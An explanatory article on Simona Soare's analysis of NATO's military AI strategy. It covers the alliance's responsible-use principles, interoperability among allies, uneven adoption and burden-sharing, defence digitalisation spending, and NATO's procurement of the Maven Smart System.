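# Simona Soare on NATO, military AI and interoperability among allies

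## Who is Simona Soare, and what did NATO's 2021 AI strategy promise?

Simona Soare is a defence researcher at Lancaster University in England. She studies how armed forces adopt new technology, especially how the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, adopts artificial intelligence (AI). In papers published since 2020, she has argued that a few allies may adopt military AI quickly while the rest do not, which would make it harder for their forces to fight together and lead to more disputes between their governments over who pays for defence. NATO has made commitments on military AI, chiefly in a strategy published in October 2021 and revised in July 2024.

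Soare is a senior associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank whose profile, *Dr Simona Soare*, is the fullest account of her career. She received a doctorate in international security in 2011. She has been a defence analyst at Romania's Ministry of Defence and an adviser to a vice-president of the European Parliament. At the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign-policy research agency, she covered transatlantic defence and cooperation between the EU and NATO. She then moved to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, which published her *Software-Defined Defence* and *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* in 2023. Her work at Lancaster University includes AI safety and pairing people with AI systems. The university's *Dr Simona Soare* lists a 2025 project on dividing tasks between them.

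She also co-chairs two panels of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a network of more than 6,000 scientists. One panel deals with AI adoption and defence interoperability, the other with AI safety and assurance (gathering evidence that a system will behave as intended). She is also a fellow of the NATO Defence College in Rome. These roles give her a close view of NATO's work and some stake in it, though her papers express her own opinions, not the alliance's. The author note to her June 2021 policy brief, *Innovation as Adaptation*, lists neither panel, so she probably took on those roles later.

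### How NATO decides and sets standards

NATO owns a few shared assets, such as a ground surveillance system. The allies own nearly all the other aircraft, ships and tanks, and each buys its own software. NATO makes decisions by consensus. It says it holds no votes at any level, from the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, down to the smallest committee. Governments consult until they have a text they can all accept. In 2021 that required agreement among 30 governments, which tends to produce general wording.

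Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to operate together, which requires compatible equipment, data, procedures and rules. NATO's official definition, in *Standardization*, is the ability "to act together coherently, effectively and efficiently" towards allied objectives. For a fighter from one country to refuel in the air from another country's tanker, for example, the aircraft's fittings must match, the crews must follow the same approach and use the same words on the radio, and their governments must permit the pairing.

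NATO allies usually agree on common equipment and procedures through Standardization Agreements, or STANAGs. One covers refuelling, and hundreds of others cover matters from ammunition sizes to formats for sharing intelligence. An ally can accept a STANAG in whole or in part, with or without reservations. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the system as "basically voluntary" and says that states can agree to make a particular standard mandatory, but generally implement standards according to their own priorities. Soare saw this as a weakness in 2021. She pointed to trouble over national compliance with NATO's 2019 requirements for secure telecommunications infrastructure, and to older problems in getting hardware and communications to work together.

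### Soare on rules and values before the strategy

In April 2020 NATO had no agreed policy on military AI. Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until that February, compared what individual allies had written in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (Hill, 2020). France's three principles were respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the responsibility of human commanders. The US Department of Defense had just adopted five, requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hill noticed that governments used much the same vocabulary, but doubted whether they would agree on how to apply it to a specific military use.

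Fourteen months later, Soare similarly wrote that allies "remain divided on the ethical and legal specifics" of using emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), NATO's label for new technologies that it expects to change warfare, including AI, autonomy and quantum computing. In the same brief she listed five motives for NATO's interest in innovation: leadership in setting global norms; the changing strategic environment, chiefly China's ambitions; keeping a technological edge; interoperability; and reforming NATO's own slow procedures.

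Soare put norms on the list because the allies defend democratic values, which adversaries try to subvert. She therefore saw building those values into the development and use of new technology as part of NATO's mission. She proposed closer technology diplomacy with like-minded countries outside the alliance, and regular digital summits with the EU to give guidance on legal and ethical questions. She thought the EU could take the lead there because it has money to invest and the power to regulate.

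The ambition is hard to square with the diagnosis, because governments that disagree among themselves about the rules will struggle to set them for everyone else. An agreed text was the obvious first step, and Soare expected one that same month, around the Brussels summit. Defence ministers did not agree the AI strategy until 21 October (NATO, 2021). Her brief came before the strategy, so it is evidence of what she thought NATO needed rather than of her view of the adopted strategy.

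### The four aims and the six principles

In the public summary of its 2021 AI strategy, NATO set out four aims. The allies would lead by example in the responsible development and use of military AI. They would speed up adoption and make AI a normal part of developing military capabilities, improving interoperability. They would protect their own AI and their ability to innovate. They would also guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

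The most specific part of the summary is its six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every type of AI application at every stage from development to deployment. They would apply, for example, to a program that picks out armoured vehicles in drone footage for an artillery unit.

| Principle | What the allies committed to | What it could mean for the vehicle-spotting program |
| --- | --- | --- |
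| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | Lawyers check that troops who rely on the program can still tell military targets from civilian ones |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, and keep human responsibility clear | An identifiable person answers for a strike that follows a false detection |
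| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, with ways to review and verify it | Investigators can find out which footage and which version of the software produced a detection |
| Reliability | Define the uses of each application and test its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life | A unit does not take a program tested over summer farmland to a snowbound front without new tests |
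| Governability | Provide for human-machine interaction, for detecting unintended consequences and for switching a system off | Operators can notice that the program has begun to flag tractors, and can stop it |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Developers look for gaps in the training images that make errors likelier in some places, or against some people |

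NATO drew on what allies had already done. Five of its six principles closely match those on the American list of 2020, if "equitable" corresponds to bias mitigation. The sixth, lawfulness, came first on the French list.

NATO said it wanted coherence among allies to "enable interoperability". But the wording leaves room for interpretation. Some form of the word "appropriate" qualifies the commitments on human judgement, transparency and human-machine interaction, and the summary contains no maximum error rate or list of decisions that a person must take. NATO called the principles a baseline, acknowledged that some allies already had their own, and said that nothing in them overrides existing national or international obligations. More detailed practices were to follow, with help from AI test centres under DIANA, NATO's planned accelerator for defence technology.

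### The review board and the 2024 revision

The Data and AI Review Board (DARB), which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, was responsible for turning the principles into working methods. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. The board's tasks were to build trust, guide adoption and give allies a forum for exchanging experience (NATO, 2022). It was also to produce toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI, without raising "unnecessary barriers" to fast adoption.

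People who run AI projects in NATO's own commands and agencies must periodically assess their own compliance with the principles, and must meet the certification standard once the board issues it. National governments "may choose" to use the same tools. Since the allies own most of the forces, the requirements cover only the smaller part of the alliance's military AI.

Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, defended the arrangement in an interview carried in Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. He described the board as a way to ensure that the principles are not just theoretical, and said that it gives guidance and sets limits. That is a fair description for NATO's own projects, but the limits are only advisory for national armies.

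Progress on the certification standard is hard to judge. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. The board may have finished anyway, but the timeline includes much smaller events.

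NATO (2024) released the revised strategy on 10 July 2024, during the Washington summit. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that it came out as a summary with few details. The new priority was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code, images or sound. The 2021 strategy came out a year before ChatGPT. NATO now distinguished narrow AI, which developers build for one task, from general-purpose models that can do many, and called it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also gave more space to disinformation.

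The allies kept the six principles and, with small changes of wording, the four aims. They replaced six desired outcomes with nine. Three of the nine matter most for interoperability:

- "Growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", which is a far broader goal than making particular systems compatible.
- The main elements of an alliance-wide arrangement for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, using test centres affiliated with DIANA.
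- Measurable steps to integrate AI into allied forces through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, by which NATO coordinates the forces that allies develop.

The defence-planning commitments are the most significant of these changes because defence planning already deals with what each ally builds and buys, while the review board can only offer its tools to national forces. The summary omits the measures and deadlines, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the commitments are.

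### Do shared principles produce compatible systems?

Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubt that the principles are enough. In *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, they argue that each of the six needs detailed guidance, and that allies will find it hard to agree on any because their ethical views, threat assessments and digital infrastructure differ. Even if they did agree, the alliance would still have "no enforcement mechanism for AI standards". The EU's AI Act is a further complication. It leaves out military uses, but Reynolds and Atalan expect it to cover many systems with both civilian and military uses, and they want the boundary made clear.

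The lack of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because NATO has never had much power to enforce its other standards either, and refuelling still works. The difference is probably that refuelling problems are easier to notice. If a fuel fitting does not match, both crews know at once and their governments have good reason to fix it, whereas two allies can interpret "appropriate levels of judgment" differently for years without anything visibly going wrong.

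In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Burak Oktenli (2026) imagines several allies linking their sensors and weapons in one network that can detect and strike a target faster than a person can review the decision. One ally requires a human to authorise each strike, while another permits automatic strikes inside an area approved beforehand. The more cautious ally might learn afterwards that it took part in a strike that its own rules forbid. Oktenli calls NATO's six commitments "principles, not thresholds", because all the allies can accept them and still have no answer to whose rule applies.

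Oktenli supports this with national documents. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate wholly without human control, while a US directive permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". That German government has since left office, so the agreement is weaker evidence of Germany's position in 2026 than in 2021, when NATO adopted the principles. Oktenli grants that the problem is not yet a crisis, but proposes that each ally declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that the shared system apply the strictest one by default and keep a record of it. The drawback is that the most cautious participant would hold back the rest.

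A reasonable reply to the CSIS objection is that principles can become engineering requirements, as the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit explained in November 2020, before the strategy came out. Governability, for instance, implies that a system must be able to detect unintended consequences and that someone must be able to deactivate it. Designers can build those functions, testers can check them, and what they learn makes the principle more exact. Reynolds and Atalan also see a use for the review board, which could coordinate the tailored data sets that allies need for AI that supports military decisions.

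Common testing would then achieve some of what enforcement cannot. Speakers at a panel described in the NATO Association of Canada's *Previous Events* argued that an AI system trained on the battlefields of Ukraine may not perform reliably elsewhere, so allies need shared benchmarks for testing and certification as well as technical standards. NATO can build on existing testing. Allied Command Transformation, which leads the alliance's military adaptation, already brings specialists together to develop and then test specifications for command systems and data, including at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability eXercise. In March 2026, a NATO test range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems.

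This answers the objection for some parts of interoperability but not others. Tests can show whether a program shuts down on command, how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and whether another country's system can read its output. If allies accept each other's results, they have a practical reason to comply even without enforcement. The certification standard would help less, because NATO planned it as a process standard, which sets out how a team should work. Two teams could follow it faithfully and still build systems that cannot exchange data. Hill's 2020 doubt still holds on whether a government should let a machine strike without human approval, because no test can decide that.

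The political agreement behind the principles has also weakened since Soare wrote about norms. In 2021 she called the Biden administration's emphasis on shared democratic values a "window of opportunity" for the alliance. *Europeanising NATO*, a November 2026 brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, describes a United States that has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in order to compete with China. It says Europeans had assumed that American policy would stay within the consensus, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the agreed principles. NATO's texts have not changed, and because the alliance works by consensus, they will stand until all 32 governments agree to replace them. A European defence ministry that buys an American system today would be wise to check for itself whether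 the system complies with the principles.

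## Why does Soare expect uneven adoption of AI to divide the allies?

Soare expected the United States to adopt military AI faster than Europe. A few allies might keep up, and the rest would come to depend on the leaders. She described this as a risk that Europeans could still avoid. She made the argument most fully in *Digital divide?*, a brief for the EUISS published in March 2020. The US Department of Defense had released its AI strategy a year earlier. Its officials promised closer work with foreign partners but did not mention NATO or the European allies in the public summary.

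### How a gap in speed becomes dependence

In 2020 the Pentagon wanted to bring in new software within three months to two years, when the average was seven and a half years. Its Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video from the Middle East, went from prototype to first upgrade in under three years. EU governments had few joint projects on military AI, none with a delivery deadline, and Soare thought Europe might need ten years to acquire similar capabilities. Washington also felt more urgency because it wanted the technology before China reached parity, while most European governments saw AI mainly as a matter of economic competitiveness.

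Soare thought it safe to assume that the Americans would adopt AI faster than the Europeans, though she saw obstacles to the American plans. A dispute over a $10 billion cloud contract had delayed the Pentagon's shared store of data and algorithms, and engineers could add AI to a new F-35 fighter far more easily than to an old F-16. The Europeans also had less old software to replace, which might let them leap ahead.

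The allies also operate a mix of new and old equipment, so their data comes in many incompatible forms. One army's vehicles might report their positions automatically while another's crews report by radio. A program built for the automatic reports cannot use the radio messages until someone converts them, so allies with older equipment find it harder to join each new American system.

Soare wrote that it was "entirely possible" that AI would follow the pattern of NATO's experience with cyber capabilities. In that case, a few allies would field advanced AI for every kind of military task. The others would either adopt simpler tools later, to stay roughly compatible, or develop a speciality that made them useful to the alliance. She described the cyber precedent in one sentence, without figures or named countries, so the analogy is weak evidence.

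The allies without advanced AI would then rely on the leaders for collective decisions, for operations, for developing new capabilities and for defence against hostile AI. For example, if an adversary inserted false images into the data used by a target-recognition program, an ally without its own specialists would have to trust a leader's warning.

Soare's main figure for the divide within Europe was that seven of 27 countries accounted for 90% of European defence research and development on AI, but she gave no source for it. Large economies would account for most of that spending anyway, and a country that does little research can still buy AI from abroad. She later gave more direct evidence in *European Defence and AI* (2021), a commentary for the Singaporean research institute RSIS. It reported that France was the only EU member with a dedicated AI strategy for defence, and warned that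 separate national projects might produce systems that could not work together.

### What dependence would do to the alliance

Soare worried first that uneven adoption would slow NATO's decisions. If an American system detected Russian units leaving their bases and Washington wanted NATO to respond within hours, allies without comparable tools would have to either accept the American reading or wait for their own analysts, and NATO cannot act until all the allies agree. Soare thought that unequal information would also encourage the United States to act alone. She cited the American withdrawal from Syria and the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Washington did act without its allies in both cases, but neither is evidence that a gap in AI makes this more likely.

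Smaller allies would also find it harder to make what Soare called "politically relevant contributions". A government that sends an infantry company or a transport aircraft to a joint operation expects some say in how commanders run it. If those forces cannot join the network that headquarters uses to run the operation, they may slow everyone else down, and their government gains little influence in return for the political risk it takes at home.

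Finally, Europeans might be drawn into an American conflict that nobody intended. US forces stationed in Europe could use AI to detect a threat and respond before the host government had formed a view, and the adversary might retaliate against the host. Soare therefore wanted Europeans to help write the rules for using AI in operations. This is the most speculative of the three harms, but the basing arrangements would create the risk even if European forces adopted AI quickly, because the host would still not control the American systems.

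### Burden-sharing and American troops

Allies quarrelled over burden-sharing, the division of the costs and risks of common defence, long before AI. Soare expected AI to make this worse because Europeans would face two large bills at once. She cited an estimate, from a 2017 Munich Security Conference report, that closing Europe's digital and capability gaps would cost $30–50 billion a year for a decade, more than EU members together spent each year on defence research and development. The estimate is older than the American AI strategy and covers more than AI, so it is a rough guide to scale.

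European governments were also still paying to fix older shortfalls, by buying equipment that their forces lacked and getting existing units ready to deploy. Washington wanted them to do this, send more troops and equipment to joint operations, raise defence budgets faster, move money into research and buy more American weapons. These demands compete. An ally that buys American aircraft gains compatibility quickly but has less money left for European research, while an ally that repairs its tanks may fall further behind on software. Soare doubted that progress on the shortfalls would satisfy Washington. Her reasoning implies that an ally could spend much more and still be criticised for buying the wrong things.

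AI might also change how many soldiers the United States keeps in Europe. Soare listed benefits of American AI there, including a better picture of the battlefield, communications that are harder to destroy, and more resilient supply lines. But if these made a battalion as useful as a larger force, American politicians who wanted to save money or shift troops to Asia would have a stronger case for withdrawing soldiers. A large presence would then become "strategically and financially untenable".

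American troops in Europe deter Russia and reassure the allies. Even a small force can deter, because an attack that killed Americans would probably bring the United States into the war. Reassurance may depend more on numbers. Soare doubted that automated warehouses, or automated equipment that rotates in and out, would reassure allies as much as soldiers do, and she admitted that nobody yet fully understood the effects on deterrence. The claim is difficult to test because even if Washington withdrew troops, its reason might be its budget or its position in Asia.

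### Lin-Greenberg's account

Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020), then a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar diagnosis in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*. He expected a split between AI "haves" and "have-nots", with the haves complaining that they did too much of the work. He cites a more concrete precedent than Soare does, NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. Many allies had few precision-guided weapons and often lacked the training to use them, so a few countries carried out most of the campaign. The precedent is also partly reassuring, since the alliance held together.

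Lin-Greenberg differs from Soare on why decisions would suffer, stressing lost time rather than unequal information. AI speeds up both sides' operations, so governments have less time to debate even if they all have the same tools. If he is right, equal adoption would remove only part of the problem. In his account, public opinion as well as money causes uneven adoption. He cited a survey in which 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans, and suggested that a German government might object to an ally's use of AI-enabled weapons on its territory. Host countries therefore have some protection against the entanglement that Soare feared, though a refusal in the middle of a crisis would itself cause a serious quarrel.

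Lin-Greenberg was more hopeful about solutions because NATO had dealt with similar problems before. In the late 1970s, analysts cut their estimate of the time the Soviet bloc needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, which left NATO four days to deliberate instead of a week. The allies gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improved their communications and held more exercises. They could delegate authority in the same way for AI-enabled warfare. He acknowledged the danger that a junior commander might use force in a way that governments did not want.

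Afghanistan offers a precedent for sharing information. More than three dozen countries arrived with computer networks that generally could not communicate with each other. NATO planners drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which let the contingents exchange battlefield information. Lin-Greenberg conceded that making AI systems compatible is much harder than building a shared network.

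Lin-Greenberg's best counter-example to Soare comes from cyber, the field she used as a warning. Estonia is small and has weak conventional forces, but its expertise gave it a leading role in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine. Soare had allowed for specialisation but thought it would lead to dependence, whereas Estonia gained influence from it. He also noted that some allies are better placed than others to collect data on a shared rival. A small country on Russia's border could supply recordings and images that larger allies need to train their systems. It might hesitate to share raw data that exposes its intelligence methods, but some techniques let several countries run a calculation on their combined data without revealing what each contributed.

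### Does the 5% pledge solve the money problem?

At The Hague in June 2025, the allies pledged to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, with 3.5% for core items such as weapons and troops and 1.5% for broader investments such as cybersecurity (Reuters, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, 2026). European allies and Canada raised core spending by nearly 20% in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026).

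Gulf Times' *Nato defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) puts the rise at $90 billion after inflation, well above the Munich estimate of $30–50 billion a year that worried Soare. For Europe as a whole, a shortage of money is a weaker explanation for slow adoption than it was in 2020. But the allies did not reserve any share of the 5% for AI, and the new money also has to pay for ammunition, air defence and soldiers.

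The money is also unevenly spread. Gulf Times describes one camp of countries with room in their budgets, led by Germany and made up mostly of Nordic and eastern European states, and another of large countries that are struggling to pay.

| Ally | Estimated core defence spending in 2026, % of GDP (Reuters) | Budget position in July 2026 (Gulf Times) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | 5.33 | Well on its way to the new targets |
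| Poland | 4.68 | Well on its way to the new targets |
| Germany | 2.69 | Plans to double spending to over €200 billion by 2030, with defence exempt from strict borrowing limits |
| United Kingdom | 2.56 | Announced an extra £15 billion, but had not found the money for a third of it |
| France | 2.22 | Plans to reach 2.5% by the end of the decade while cutting its deficit |
| Italy | 2.1 | Takes most of this year's increase from domestic security, such as policing |

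This differs from the divide Soare described. France, the only EU state with a defence AI strategy in 2021, is now short of money, while the Baltic states spend the largest shares of GDP. But Lithuania's 5.33% of a small economy buys far less than Germany's 2.69% of Europe's largest, and much of the cost of military AI, such as secure computing and specialist staff, does not fall in proportion to a country's size. The pledge is therefore likely to widen Germany's lead over the other Europeans, and may let the Baltic states afford a speciality but probably not a full range of systems. Spain is harder to place because its government refuses to go above 2.1%, but Gulf Times expects it to put much of any new money into technologies that also have civilian uses, which could include AI.

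NATO presents its innovation work as a way to steer allies' extra funds towards the most modern defence technologies. In its 2025 Rapid Adoption Action Plan, it aimed to adopt new technology within 24 months in most cases, but left funding to "national budgetary processes". Slower allies therefore get encouragement and a target date, but no extra money from NATO.

The old complaint about European free-riding on defence is now somewhat weaker. Five European allies spend a larger share of GDP on core defence than the United States, which spends 3.17%. Norway also spent more per person than the United States in 2025, according to an April 2026 update to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025). Even so, the Atlantic Council describes rising transatlantic tension over issues including Iran and Greenland. Soare was right to doubt that higher budgets would be enough to satisfy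 Washington, but the disputes over Iran and Greenland did not begin with AI.

### Which allies have adopted military AI?

A system that the allies share is the strongest evidence against a simple split. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines data from many sources to help staff plan operations. It reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026). All 32 allies have access, as Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that November. If an Estonian and an American officer at NATO's operational headquarters can consult the same data, the unequal information that Soare feared becomes less of a problem there, although the allies still depend on American technology for the system.

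Access at headquarters is different from adoption by national forces. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, by Rozouvan, reports that Maven was already in use in nine NATO countries when the alliance bought it. In the other 23, it was not yet in use. Some staff who have access do not want it. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer leading the rollout, told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system but that many officers of his own rank prefer to "stick with the PowerPoint".

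The United States is well ahead in adopting AI. American commands worldwide were using Maven heavily before NATO adopted it, Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The Pentagon has since decided to fund the system long-term across all its armed services, according to heise online's *Palantir*. Germany has the money to follow and called such technology a priority, but it had yet to choose a system when ForkLog covered its plans. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Defence digitalisation*, a study that covers Britain, France, Germany and Poland, points to unfinished work on secure cloud computing.

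Published strategies are limited evidence of adoption. *NATO in the Technopolar World* (Akilli, 2026) counts about 27 of the 32 allies as having a dedicated national AI document. Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia are among those without a finished one. These documents are general plans, mostly for the civilian economy, and Akilli warns that having a strategy does not mean having a capability in the field. Akilli, who writes for a Turkish think tank, also ranks Türkiye among the most advanced allies, though Lin-Greenberg had cited a study that put it near the lower end for AI readiness. The two assessments are six years apart and measure different things.

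Analysts disagree even about whether the allies' machines can work together. Oktenli thinks NATO has largely solved the engineering problems for autonomous systems and still has to settle whose rules govern a strike. That seems too optimistic for AI more broadly. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies pledged to make their planned AI models and military cloud interoperable, and ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* describes European command systems that still cannot easily share data. ECFR also judges that no other ally has digitally integrated its forces on the same scale as the United States. On this evidence, the widest gap in 2026 is between the United States and all the other allies, including the large European countries that Soare thought best placed to keep up. Quarrels over AI and burden-sharing are therefore more likely between the United States and Europe than between large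 and small European countries.

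## Why does Soare put data and old computer systems before AI?

In her early papers, Soare asked which allies would adopt military AI first. By August 2023 she had turned to what armed forces need before they can use it. In *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, Soare (2023) argued that European forces must make significant progress on data and digital systems before they can seriously consider using advanced AI on the battlefield. NATO calls this work digital transformation, and EU bodies call it the digitalisation of defence. It involves rebuilding data, networks, skills and procedures so that forces can share and use data.

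Soare distinguishes digital transformation from digitisation, which only turns existing records into electronic ones. If a mechanic fills in a paper form saying that a tank needs a new gearbox, scanning that form is digitisation. After a digital transformation, the mechanic's entry would order the part and immediately show headquarters that the unit has one fewer working tank. An AI program that chooses units for a mission needs that live record, because a form scanned last week may already be out of date.

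In 2023, European forces still widely logged the readiness of people and equipment by hand. When the EU organised joint purchases to replace ammunition sent to Ukraine, governments struggled to report quickly how much they had left. An industry representative told Soare that some countries had gone a decade or more without security-critical updates to key systems. Soare counted only France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO as users of defence cloud services, which store and process data in shared data centres.

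### How separate data stores limit AI

European allies run thousands of digital systems, and for three decades they built them to store and use their own data separately. Suppose one navy has an AI program for recognising submarines, and another ally's sonar recordings would improve it. NATO and European forces share data on a need-to-know basis by default, so the owner releases it only to people who need it for a particular task. This protects secrets, but the first navy may not know that the recordings exist, which would make them hard to request.

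Even when the two navies have permission to share data, they may label sounds differently, which adds to the problem of incompatible formats that Soare described in 2020. She wrote that sharing had improved most within the same type of service, such as between two navies, and remained limited between different services, even those of the same country. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also says that differences in how allies manage data cause daily difficulties in sharing intelligence.

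Older standards can also discard information that AI could use. ECFR gives the example of Link 16, NATO's secure standard for exchanging battlefield data, which dates from a time when computers could not handle raw sensor data from many sources. A radar turns its echoes into confirmed targets and shares only the targets. It discards uncertain echoes as clutter, although combining echoes from several radars might reveal a drone that no single radar could identify. A better AI program at headquarters would not solve this, because the discarded echoes never reach it.

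Soare also extended her 2021 warning about separate national projects, arguing that they could reduce the interoperability allies already had. For example, two armies might exchange positions through a crude old format that both their systems support. If each then buys a modern command system that organises data in its own way, both armies improve individually but may lose that link. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council gave a similar warning about the allies' higher defence budgets, saying that without guidance the money may go to older platforms and produce "fragmentation at greater scale".

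Ukraine's experience supports Soare's order of priorities. ECFR thinks commentators give particular drones too much credit for Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026, and give too little to Delta, Ukraine's command system. Delta connects sensors, weapons and units across all the armed forces, regardless of who made the equipment. But Ukraine has a single military command, while NATO has to connect the forces of 32 governments.

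### What did countries spend on digital capabilities?

Soare compiled estimates of digital spending in 2022–23 from national, NATO and EU sources. The row for the six European countries combined is the sum of her figures.

| Country | Defence budget, $ billion | Digital spending, $ billion | Digital share of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 64.5 | 5.3 | 8.3% |
| France | 46.7 | 2.8–3.2 | 6.0–6.8% |
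| Netherlands | 16.8 | 0.6–1.1 | 3.6–6.0% |
| Germany | 53.2 | 1.1–1.4 | 2.0–2.6% |
| Italy | 27.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.9–1.8% |
| Spain | 13.6 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| Six European countries together | 222.4 | 10.1–11.6 | 4.5–5.2% |
| United States | 816.7 | 55.2 | 6.8% |

The United States spent about five times as much as the six European countries combined. Most of that difference came from its larger defence budget. If the six had matched the American share of 6.8%, they would have spent about $15 billion, still little more than a quarter of the American total.

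The share of the budget spent on digital capabilities varied most among the Europeans. Britain's share was about 20 times Spain's and also exceeded that of the United States. Britain and France together accounted for at least 70% of European spending on them. Because of these differences, a British headquarters and a Spanish brigade may find it hard to exchange data even if no American forces are involved.

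Soare cautioned that the figures are not fully comparable. European governments do not report software, IT and digital services as separate budget lines. The French, Italian and Spanish budgets separate new investment from maintenance, while other countries' figures may mix them. The German figure leaves out digital funding in a special off-budget defence fund, so Germany's real share was higher.

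High spending may also reflect the cost of old equipment. Britain was trying to integrate or replace more than 2,000 legacy systems, which are older equipment or software still in use but hard to connect to newer systems. A 2019 estimate put the cost of replacing six critical ones at $14.1 billion over a decade. The table is therefore better evidence of how much governments spent than of how well their systems worked.

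### Why did Soare expect NATO to miss its 2030 milestones?

NATO wants to be able to conduct multi-domain operations by 2030, in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace use shared data to act together. Soare forecast in 2023 that the alliance would probably miss its milestones without major changes in procurement, budgets, data-sharing and investment, and that the European allies would struggle most. Skills were another obstacle. NATO itself judged that at least 10% of its workforce had to be digitally literate by 2030, five times the level at the time.

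Soare's main reason was slow procurement. She estimated from interviews with industry representatives that a European defence ministry needs at least a decade to plan and carry out a digital programme. Developing a concept takes two to three years on average, procurement can double or triple that, and delivery adds three or four years or more. These figures add up to between about seven and 16 years, depending on how one reads the procurement figure, so a decade is a reasonable middle estimate but not a minimum.

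Soare contrasted this with industry, where she said digital transformation takes under two years on average. She cited a newspaper article about small businesses, which do not have to connect warships or protect military secrets. Her national timetables are better evidence. German, Italian and Spanish projects ran to 2030 or, in most cases, 2035, and a Norwegian one would take at least ten years. The German business-software company SAP, which could gain from higher defence spending on IT, supported her research. Still, Germany's chief of defence shared her view that procurement was slow, complaining in July 2023 that it could not keep up with innovation.

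Soare also cited an audit of the 2021 accounts of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. In a statement on its internal controls, published with the audit, the command reported obsolete IT, poor support and missing links between information systems, and said that repeated delays in modernisation had created "an unacceptable level of operational risk". This was an admission by the people who used the systems, although they also had a reason to stress the problems if they wanted money for new ones.

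### Has NATO moved faster than she expected?

NATO's use of the Maven Smart System is the best evidence that the alliance can move faster. Janes reported that NATO took six months to buy the system, one of its quickest procurements ever. NATO finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's IT. Maven reached full technical capability 15 months later. It now has more than 10,000 users, according to Colonel Arnel David in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

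Maven also addresses part of the need-to-know problem. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, NATO staff can attach that condition to the file, and the system keeps the image out of targeting work. Data owners may be more willing to share if software enforces their conditions. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system complies with two NATO standards, STANAGs 4774 and 4778, which cover security labels and how to attach them to data.

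This does not contradict Soare's estimate of a decade, because NATO bought a product that the Pentagon had been developing since 2017 and installed it in its own headquarters. By mid-2026, David's team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. That is fast for a team of eight, but Britain alone had more than 2,000 systems to integrate or replace. In August 2026, NATO still described introducing Maven across all of Allied Command Operations' subordinate headquarters as a further step.

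David told the same audience that an AI model pointed at only one system does not get "a whole picture", which is close to Soare's argument. But NATO introduced Maven before it had finished rebuilding its networks and used it to connect the data, so digital transformation and AI adoption can proceed together. Soare is right that AI needs usable data, but forces can start using AI in one headquarters before the whole organisation is ready.

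NATO's other digital projects leave little time to spare. NCIA plans to finish merging several of NATO's secret networks by the end of 2027 and to complete a cloud service for restricted information by 2029. In November 2025 a senior official said that NATO had the equipment for a classified cloud system but no policy for certifying it as secure (Defense One, 2025). Amazon's AWS has since become the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all the allies, according to Tucker (2026) in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*. A Romanian commander said that NATO was behind some of its members in cloud adoption, according to John Hill (2026) in *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption*.

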